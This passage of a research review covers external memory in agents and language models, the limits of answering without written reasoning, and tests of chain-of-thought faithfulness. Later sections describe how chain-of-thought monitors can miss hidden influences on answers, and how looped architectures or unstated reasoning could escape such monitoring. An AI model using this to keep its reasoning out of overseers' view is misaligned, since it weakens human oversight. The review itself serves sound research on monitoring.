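The trail did raise the average at every size, and it was only one pixel wide, compared with three for the drawn paths. A more visible trail might have helped more. Another useful test would be to show an agent a trail left by a different agent. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from the information in the trail, regardless of which agent left it.

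A living organism provides clearer evidence that a self-made trail can help. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a brain, leaves slime wherever it goes. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (2012), Reid, Latty and colleagues placed sugar behind a U-shaped barrier. On clean agar, 96% of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. Only 33% of another 24 did so on agar already coated with slime, which hid the organism's own trail. Without the barrier, the coating made no difference.

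Reid and colleagues also gave slime moulds a choice between a clean path and one covered in slime left by another slime mould. Of 40, 39 chose the clean path. The slime falsely marked the other path as explored, so they avoided a place they had never visited. Slime moulds also have internal memory. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the organism, describes how tubes in its body thicken near food and so encode where the food was.

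### Agents that can write a note

Martin and colleagues' agent leaves its trail automatically and can't choose what to record. Other researchers have given agents a small store and actions for writing to it. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999), a simulated cart has to drive to a loading point and back, but can't see whether it is loaded. The places in between look the same in both directions, so a cart without memory can't know which way to go. The researchers gave it one bit of external memory, which it saw along with its surroundings, and two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. Each write delayed the cart slightly, by one time step.

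The cart earned a reward only for completing the trip. Peshkin and colleagues did 50 runs with each of two learning methods. In most runs with each method, the cart learned to use the bit and made the trip in the fewest possible steps, although in some runs it found this solution and then lost it. When they added a second loading point, where loading brought a penalty, only one method worked reliably. The other assigned equal blame to every action in a failed attempt, including the sensible ones.

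Reinforcement-learning agents that can write notes often fail to learn to use even a single bit. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to reach a cookie, but an invisible force usually pushes it down when it tries to move up. Pressing a button turns the force off, and one bit is enough to record this. Yet neither of the two standard learning methods they tried solved the task consistently. The agent could write "the force is off" without pressing the button. Its training had taught it to expect a high reward whenever the bit had that value, so it expected one even after writing a false note.

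A simpler task shows how this can undo a good policy. The agent must take three actions in order, a₁, a₂ and a₃, to earn a reward of 1. Everything looks the same throughout, but the agent can save its latest action in memory. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Starting correctly with a₁ is worth γ², because the reward comes two steps later. In the correct sequence, the reward comes on the next action after a₂ is saved. The memory doesn't show whether a₁ came first, so a method that estimates value from only one step ahead values starting with a₂ at γ, which is larger than γ². The agent then skips a₁ and earns nothing. In training, it kept switching between the perfect policy and one that earned nothing.

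Training on longer stretches of experience helps agents learn to store information outside themselves. In the cookie task, a method that used 20 steps of experience at a time did far better than one that used five. When Deverett and colleagues trained agents on their timing task in segments of 10 steps instead of 100, the memoryless agent did much worse, but the agent with internal memory didn't. An agent that stores information outside itself has to learn that an early action is useful because it leads to a later reward, which is hard if training rarely connects the two.

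Toro Icarte and colleagues also restricted what the agent could write. Their agent could only decide whether to save its current observation in a short list, so it couldn't record something that hadn't happened. Across 30 runs of each task, agents with this list solved corridor mazes in which agents with an LSTM did no better than chance. In two other grid tasks, the agents with the list succeeded in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies. These agents learned to use an external store more easily than internal memory.

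The agents described so far were rewarded only for reaching a goal, completing a trip or timing an interval correctly, not for storing information. Some more recent agents learn the same way. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Memory-R1, which learns from task rewards when to add, update or delete entries in its memory.

Other researchers reward memory use directly. In *Learning What to Memorize* (2021), the agent also gets an internal reward for forming useful memories. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains agents with a separate model that scores the quality of each memory operation. This can make learning easier because the agent gets feedback on a note before the task ends. But it also makes writing notes weaker evidence that the agent relies on them. An agent rewarded for its notes may write good ones and never use them, whereas an agent rewarded only for the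 task has little reason to keep writing notes that don't help it, especially if writing takes time.

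## Language models answering without written reasoning

Agents learned to store information in their surroundings because they had no internal memory. A language model has plenty of internal memory, but it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it has to produce a token. Writing lets it take more steps. Researchers apply the removal test by making the model answer immediately, to find out how much it can do without writing.

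### Following a ball through cup swaps

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes each token through a stack of layers. At any token, layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed there and at earlier tokens, but not what layer 11 computed. Intermediate results therefore move only up the stack within a step. They can return to the first layer only through the token the model chooses, which becomes input at the next step.

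Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups. Someone swaps the cups in places 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. The ball moves to place 5, stays there, moves to 4 and ends at 1. Each step depends on the one before. If a model used one layer per swap, it could track at most sixty swaps with sixty layers. If it wrote "5, 5, 4, 1" as it went, it would need to work out only one swap per token and could continue until its context window was full.

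A model could also take a shortcut by combining swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together send whatever is in place 2 to place 5, and the last two send whatever is in place 5 to place 1. The model can work out both combinations at the same time, then join them to get from place 2 to place 1. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, 64 take six and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, so a deep model could in principle handle a long list, but training may not teach it to.

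### What transformers can compute in theory

Theorists compare transformers with circuits built from simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, where a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes that, if standard conjectures are right, such a transformer therefore can't directly determine whether two points in a network are connected.

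A theorem by David Barrington implies that following a ball among five cups through any list of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, a model with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball through lists of every length without written reasoning. With three or four cups, the problem is in TC⁰.

A chain of thought removes this limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that transformers that may write a number of intermediate tokens polynomial in the input length can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) covers models with fixed-precision numbers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes that result as showing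 that writing lets a model with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the assumptions behind these results. The numbers of layers and attention heads stay constant while the input can be arbitrarily long, and numerical precision usually grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The theorems therefore don't rule out a sixty-layer model that follows a hundred swaps. They also concern only what some choice of weights could compute, so they don't establish whether training will find those weights.

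Experiments broadly agree with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning helped only on benchmarks built from problems that theorists consider inherently serial, and not on tasks in TC⁰. It also cites a 2021 test in which a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. Such results can't confirm the theorems, because benchmark questions have limited length, while a complexity class describes how difficulty grows as problems get longer without limit.

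### How deep real models are

For a particular model, one can calculate how long a computation it can do between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no interpretable intermediate step, such as a chain of thought. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, specify which steps count as interpretable. Roughly, they count text from a model that first learned to imitate human writing, but not internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself. The online version from Redwood Research, where they work, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

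depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where d is the number of values in each activation vector, n is the length of the context in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per vector and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds only 60 to this, whereas doubling the layers doubles it. A length penalty in training leaves it unchanged.

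No chain-of-thought model with public weights has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Other designs could raise it much faster. With a method like Coconut, every vector the model feeds back to itself adds the depth of the whole stack. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so its depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops.

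A model's depth limits what it can do without writing out its reasoning, but researchers need to test the model on actual tasks to find out how much of that capacity it has learned to use.

### Three minutes of human work

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes the largest such test, from their June 2026 paper *Think Fast*. They and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

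The researchers compared these different tasks by how long each one takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and for others the researchers timed people in small trials. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and had it estimate the missing ones.

They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as

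p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks that take people a time t, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon isn't a sharp limit. If b is 0.5, the model still succeeds on 20% of tasks that are sixteen times as long as h, and fails on 20% of tasks that are sixteen times as short.

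GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks found that horizons doubled every 182 days when models could reason in writing. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

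The human times are the most doubtful part of this method, since a language model estimated many of them. But the doubling time was roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured times. They also measured each question's difficulty without human times, using the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older model, needed to solve it across eight attempts. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure doubled every 437 days.

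The estimate for GPT-5.5 is much less certain than the trend, with a confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes. Some questions also test recall of facts, which a model can do quickly no matter how long a person takes. But a model trained to reason in writing may perform below its ability when it has to answer in an unfamiliar short format, so Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning.

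### Counting to 300 before answering

Meaningless dots can help a model answer if it has been trained to use them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought helped merely by giving the model more computation. They replaced it with rows of dots of various lengths and found no benefit. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, reaching perfect accuracy on some tasks, but only after training designed for this purpose.

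Newer models gain from filler without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised its score to 51%, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. Results on generated arithmetic problems were more varied.

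| Correct immediate answers to arithmetic problems | Problem only | With numbers from 1 to 100 | With the problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The fall for Gemini 3 Pro may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and some prompts lead to more reasoning than others. The small changes for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. But dots nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model.

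Whether filler text helps can also depend on which filler is used. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3-235B various fillers before it answered. All of them helped on a task that involved counting variables. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers, Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to almost zero.

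Filler doesn't get around the limit on serial computation. All the filler tokens pass through the same layers, and they carry no intermediate results back to the first layer. They do give the model more positions at which to work in parallel. Brauer and colleagues found signs of this when they decoded DeepSeek V3's activations as it solved systems of equations. With dots as filler, intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. In another task, the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it got the answer wrong despite the dots, both numbers were usually present in its activations, but their sum was missing.

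### Facts that have to be looked up in order

Answering without written reasoning is harder for models when they need one fact to look up the next. For example, to answer "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", a model has to recall the age before it can recall the element. Researchers call each recalled fact a hop, so this question has two hops.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt wrote multi-hop questions about facts that models already knew, designed so that models couldn't score well by guessing common answers. With the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. On four-hop questions, every model did about as well as chance. A person who knows the facts can work through these questions quickly, and a model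 allowed to write out its reasoning could record each intermediate answer in a few words.

The difficulty seems to be recalling facts from the weights one after another. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got over 75% of four-hop questions right. Models were also better at adding several independent numbers from memory, which they can recall in parallel. Opus 4.5 got 86% right when it had to add two such numbers, but only 7% when it then had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum.

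A likely reason is that models can look up a particular fact only in certain layers. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biran and others found that models identify the first answer in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. If the first answer comes too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that hold the second fact. Biran and colleagues copied activations from late layers back into early ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing the first answer down also makes it available to the early layers.

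How a model learned facts also affects whether it can combine them without writing out its reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models further on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training.

A three-minute horizon is an average over very different tasks, and models can fail at some that look surprisingly simple. According to an informal observation in a reader's comment on Ward and colleagues' article, GPT-5.5 without reasoning can't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with another word.

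### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers ran 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra got at least 98% right on ten benchmarks, and that the curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers didn't believe this figure. Astra had done too well for a precise estimate, because the benchmarks contained too few long tasks it could fail. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

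The researchers concluded that Astra's time horizon was between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. A reader objected that there was no evidence for the imaginary benchmark failures included in the estimate. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would surely fail at many long ones. But the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and using three instead of ten roughly doubles the typical estimate.

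The actual scores are better evidence of a large improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and averaged 19.5 percentage points higher. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics, and from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. Gains on number puzzles were smaller, from 25% to 31% on sudoku and from 3% to 15% on KenKen. Some of the improvement may be due to Astra's different prompt, which the researchers say helped it answer without reasoning.

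In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested the model on 24 questions he wrote himself, which it can't have seen in training. Several were versions of the same question, each one step longer than the last. The shortest goes from Belgrade to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in his surname, and then to the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

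| How the question leads to Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Names the city | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra could manage about four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Subramani thinks that even the questions Astra often got wrong would take a person who knew the facts under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated horizon.

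The cause of the improvement is unclear. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that these reports had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the looping. Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suggests that looping may help more than depth alone implies, because passing through the early layers again gives the model another chance to look up a fact there. This would fit Biran and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested it on Astra.

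Baert points out in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that some looped designs have no fixed limit on serial computation. If a model saves memory by letting later loops overwrite the cached activations of earlier ones, the first loop at one token can read what a late loop computed at the previous token. Serial computation can then continue from token to token without passing through the written text. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way.

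Baert also gave models long lists of calculations and asked only for the final value. In the first test, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. But for some simple lists, Astra could predict the result without doing every step. Baert then used only swaps, as in the cup example, or only operations such as addition and subtraction that make such guessing harder. All the models did worse, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as any other model.

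### Necessary reasoning that leaves something out

As models do more without writing, it becomes more important to know which answers still depend on a chain of thought and what that chain reveals. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may need to write for one part of a task and not for another. They therefore find it too simple to assume, as an earlier view did, that if a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning will be informative about how it got there. They illustrate four levels of necessity with a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to find out whether the patient's age affected the answer.

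| Level | What the model needs its chain of thought for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model knows the diagnosis at once and writes a justification for it. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but could take account of age in a single step afterwards. |
| 2 | Processing the factor that the monitor is looking for | Age subtly biases the written reasoning and can't affect the answer separately from it. |
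| 3.m | Devoting at least m tokens in a row mainly to that factor | The model has to work on the patient's age for m tokens. |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table. To test for Level 1, Bürger and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after the words "The final answer is:". They counted the chain as necessary if the model then gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. The chain then can't be merely a justification for an answer the model could already produce without it.

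In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using facts about a patient. The researchers deleted one fact at a time and sampled 1,000 or more chains of thought with and without it. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. For instance, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. This calculation assumes that the model would get no more answers right without the fact's influence than it does when the fact is missing.

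Among cases where the model needed its chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers. A field called "query on thyroxine", which concerns a thyroid hormone used as a medicine, influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason for the diagnosis. Another language model judged whether each chain did so, and it didn't count chains that only repeated the fact from the prompt. The researchers checked samples of its judgments by hand and agreed with nearly all of them.

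Bürger and colleagues tested whether these two facts affected the answer only at the end, after the model had done the necessary reasoning about something else. They took chains written without the fact and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on its answer. They then added the fact to the prompt while keeping the chain and the activations behind it unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Both facts therefore worked mostly by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it, which puts them at Level 2 or higher, even though the text didn't mention their influence.

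The evidence so far comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues can tell how often a fact must have influenced a model's answers, but not which answers it influenced. They expect chains of thought to become informative when a model has to spend enough consecutive tokens on the factor in question, unless training has taught it to hide or garble its reasoning. They haven't tested this, but they think an earlier experiment in which monitors performed almost perfectly was probably such a case.

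## Language models continuing from a corrupted reasoning step

A model that can answer a question without a chain of thought may still follow the chain when it writes one. Researchers check this with corruption tests, in which they insert an error into the chain and see whether the answer reflects the error.

### Cut chains and inserted mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the model's reasoning chains were three to six sentences long. In one experiment, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, a second language model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued reasoning from there before answering.

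In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had multiplied the two figures and correctly chosen 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

| Questions | Accuracy with a chain | Points gained from the chain | Answers changed by cutting the chain | Answers changed by a mistake |
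|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 43% | 15 | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 43% | 1 | 26% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63% | 4 | 11% | 20% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 66% | −5 | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 71% | 4 | 12% | 21% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 84% | 3 | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 90% | 2 | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 1 | 2% | 7% |

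*The last two columns are approximate averages over the points at which the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.*

Lanham and colleagues found little connection between how much a chain improved accuracy and how much the model relied on it. On the logic questions, for example, the chain hardly improved accuracy, yet inserting a mistake changed nearly a third of the answers. Accuracy itself was a better predictor of reliance, with mistakes changing more answers where the model was less accurate. But low-confidence answers may change after any disturbance. The model also regenerated the rest of each chain with some randomness, so some answers would have changed even without a mistake.

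To study the effect of model size, the researchers removed the chain of reasoning and measured how often models still gave the same answer. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less, and every model changed its answers less on easier sums. Reliance on the chain therefore seemed to depend on how hard the task was for the model.

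### Three ways to continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this dependence with a more controlled corruption experiment. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and kept questions that it had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then changed a single step at the one-quarter, halfway or three-quarter point of the chain, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

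They sorted the continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. In one of their examples, someone has five apples and buys three more. In the altered step, she buys seven more, which makes 12.

| Outcome | How the model continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Silent bypass | It states that she has 8 apples and doesn't mention the 7. | 8 |
| Self-correction | It points out that the problem gives 3, not 7, and adds again. | 8 |
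| Error propagation | It states that she now has 12 apples. | 12 |

The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult tasks in logic, language and arithmetic). Jia and Mu classified 21,238 continuations in total.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
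| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors propagated more often on the harder sets. They also propagated more often when they came early in the chain (33.5% at the first quarter, 22.5% at the last), partly because more steps remained to build on them.

The distinction between silent bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the count of propagated errors. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the unclear cases. Among continuations that did not propagate the error, the share it labeled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. The number of propagated errors stayed the same, because that label depends on the final answer.

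Jia and Mu also had two people independently label 500 continuations. The two always agreed on whether an error had propagated, and their labels for this matched the published ones 96% of the time. Agreement with the published labels fell to 76% when silent bypass and self-correction counted as different outcomes, mainly because the published labels overcount self-correction.

The check also found that 14 of 35 continuations labelled as propagation in BIG-Bench Hard, the set with the highest figure, had reached the right answer. They were mislabelled because the scoring program misread answers that were words or option letters. In a small random sample, the two people found propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, where the published labels gave 44%, in 15% for MMLU, and in none for GSM8K. The order of the three sets is the same, but the sample had only 25 continuations from BIG-Bench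 Hard and 27 from MMLU, so the difference between those two could easily be chance.

### Harder tasks and more damaging errors

The best evidence that difficulty has an effect comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and Jia and Mu made the same five kinds of change. Errors propagated in 7.5% of continuations in high-school psychology, where Gemma had answered 93% of questions correctly, and in 52.2% in college mathematics, where it had answered 36% correctly. Gemma seems to have relied more on its notes when the task was harder, much as people set more reminders when they have more to remember.

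GSM8K is harder to compare with the other two sets because its errors were of a different type. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or swapped an operation, such as addition for subtraction. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they changed the wording, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion. To separate the effects of difficulty and error type, they added wording errors to GSM8K and numerical errors to multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

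| Share of errors that propagated | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Wording errors | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical errors propagated about sixteen times as often on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K. The size of the error made little difference. Adding just 1 to a number led to propagation in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic.

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than type of error. Their statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to error type. But on multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated more than three times as often as wording errors. The model largely fails to capture this difference because its hardest level contains only numerical errors, whose effect it attributes to difficulty. A version without that separate level still attributes 97.1% to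 difficulty, but fewer than 2,000 of its 28,584 continuations had numerical errors outside GSM8K.

On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, Gemma propagated numerical errors (18.9% and 16.2% of cases) slightly less often than wording errors (22.6% and 24.2%). A wrong number in an arithmetic chain goes straight into the next calculation but may be irrelevant in a logical expression, which suggests why the type of error matters. Errors therefore seem most likely to propagate when the task is hard for the model and the next step uses the part the experimenter changed.

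### Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with two other small models.

| Accuracy before any change, then share of errors that propagated | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

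Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, but its accuracy is lower and errors propagate more often throughout. Numerical errors propagated in about 12% of its continuations on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. The other half of the matched comparison failed because, when Jia and Mu inserted a confident wrong answer into a GSM8K chain, Llama usually treated it as the end of the solution and wrote nothing more.

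DeepSeek-R1-Distill followed errors much less often than its accuracy would suggest. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, which they think taught the model to check itself. Any such effect would be indirect, because the model learned to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. Jia and Mu didn't test the original Qwen model, so they can't separate the effect of this training from other differences between model families.

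Where Jia and Mu put the errors may matter even more. A reasoning model such as this one writes a long thinking section before its response to the user, and they changed steps only in the response. If the thinking section was still in the model's context, the model could take the right answer from there without checking anything. They also had the model always pick its most likely next token, which may explain why it scored 38.5% on GSM8K when its published score is about 85%.

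### What silent bypass leaves open

Jia and Mu infer from the high rate of bypass on easy tasks that, on those tasks, "the model ignores its own reasoning" and a monitor would learn nothing from reading it. This doesn't follow, because the model keeps writing after the altered step and may redo the calculation in the new text. In one of their examples, the altered step gives "not(True)" as true. Gemma then writes out the whole expression again with the correct value and gets the right answer. Gemma didn't rely on the altered step, but it may still have needed to write the calculation down. Testing this would require making it answer immediately after the error.

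Other experiments suggest that a chain can contain both necessary and dispensable steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step by its effect on the answer and finds that only a small number matter, scattered among others that contribute very little. Because it scores steps one at a time, the method could miss two steps that each make up for the loss of the other. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaces intermediate results in two tasks for which models need a chain. The final answers often change as they would if the model had calculated with the new values.

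Error propagation is also hard to interpret because Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. On hard multiple-choice questions, many of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If Gemma guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, its 36% accuracy in college mathematics would mean that more than half of its correct answers were lucky. A model that guessed correctly has no sound reasoning to return to, and almost any disturbance could change its answer. However, Jia and Mu found that words and numbers from the altered step reappeared more often in continuations with wrong answers, so the model was using the errors at least some of the time.

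All seven of Jia and Mu's kinds of change to the chain introduce an error. Harmless changes, which other researchers have tried, would help show how much of the damage comes from altering the chain at all rather than from the error.

### Recovering by writing more

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times from each changed version. Some changes were harmful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far.

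The models nearly always recovered, though less reliably when the change came early, and the smallest model did worst. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it kept the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then expressed less doubt and often stopped sooner. About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, but only about 8% did after a paraphrase. After most other changes, the proportion rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

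A wrong step lengthened the thinking by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. These models often used further text to find the error and return to the problem, so they weren't ignoring their chains. Success also depended more on the skill of the model that continued the chain than on which model had started it. The smallest model solved about 67% of the problems when it continued chains from QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, while QwQ-32B solved 97% when it continued the smallest model's chains.

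Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could solve, so their results don't show what happens when a problem is near a model's limit. Models are also much worse at recovering from a whole line of bad reasoning than from one bad step. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with a complete solution that ended in a wrong answer, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

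Smaller models were sometimes more robust than larger ones in these experiments. When Yang and colleagues inserted the opening of a solution to an unrelated problem, the smallest model (7 billion parameters) scored 1.3 times as high as the largest (70 billion). The larger models were better at recognizing such text as irrelevant when asked about it, but they were also more likely to continue that line of reasoning when it appeared in their own thinking.

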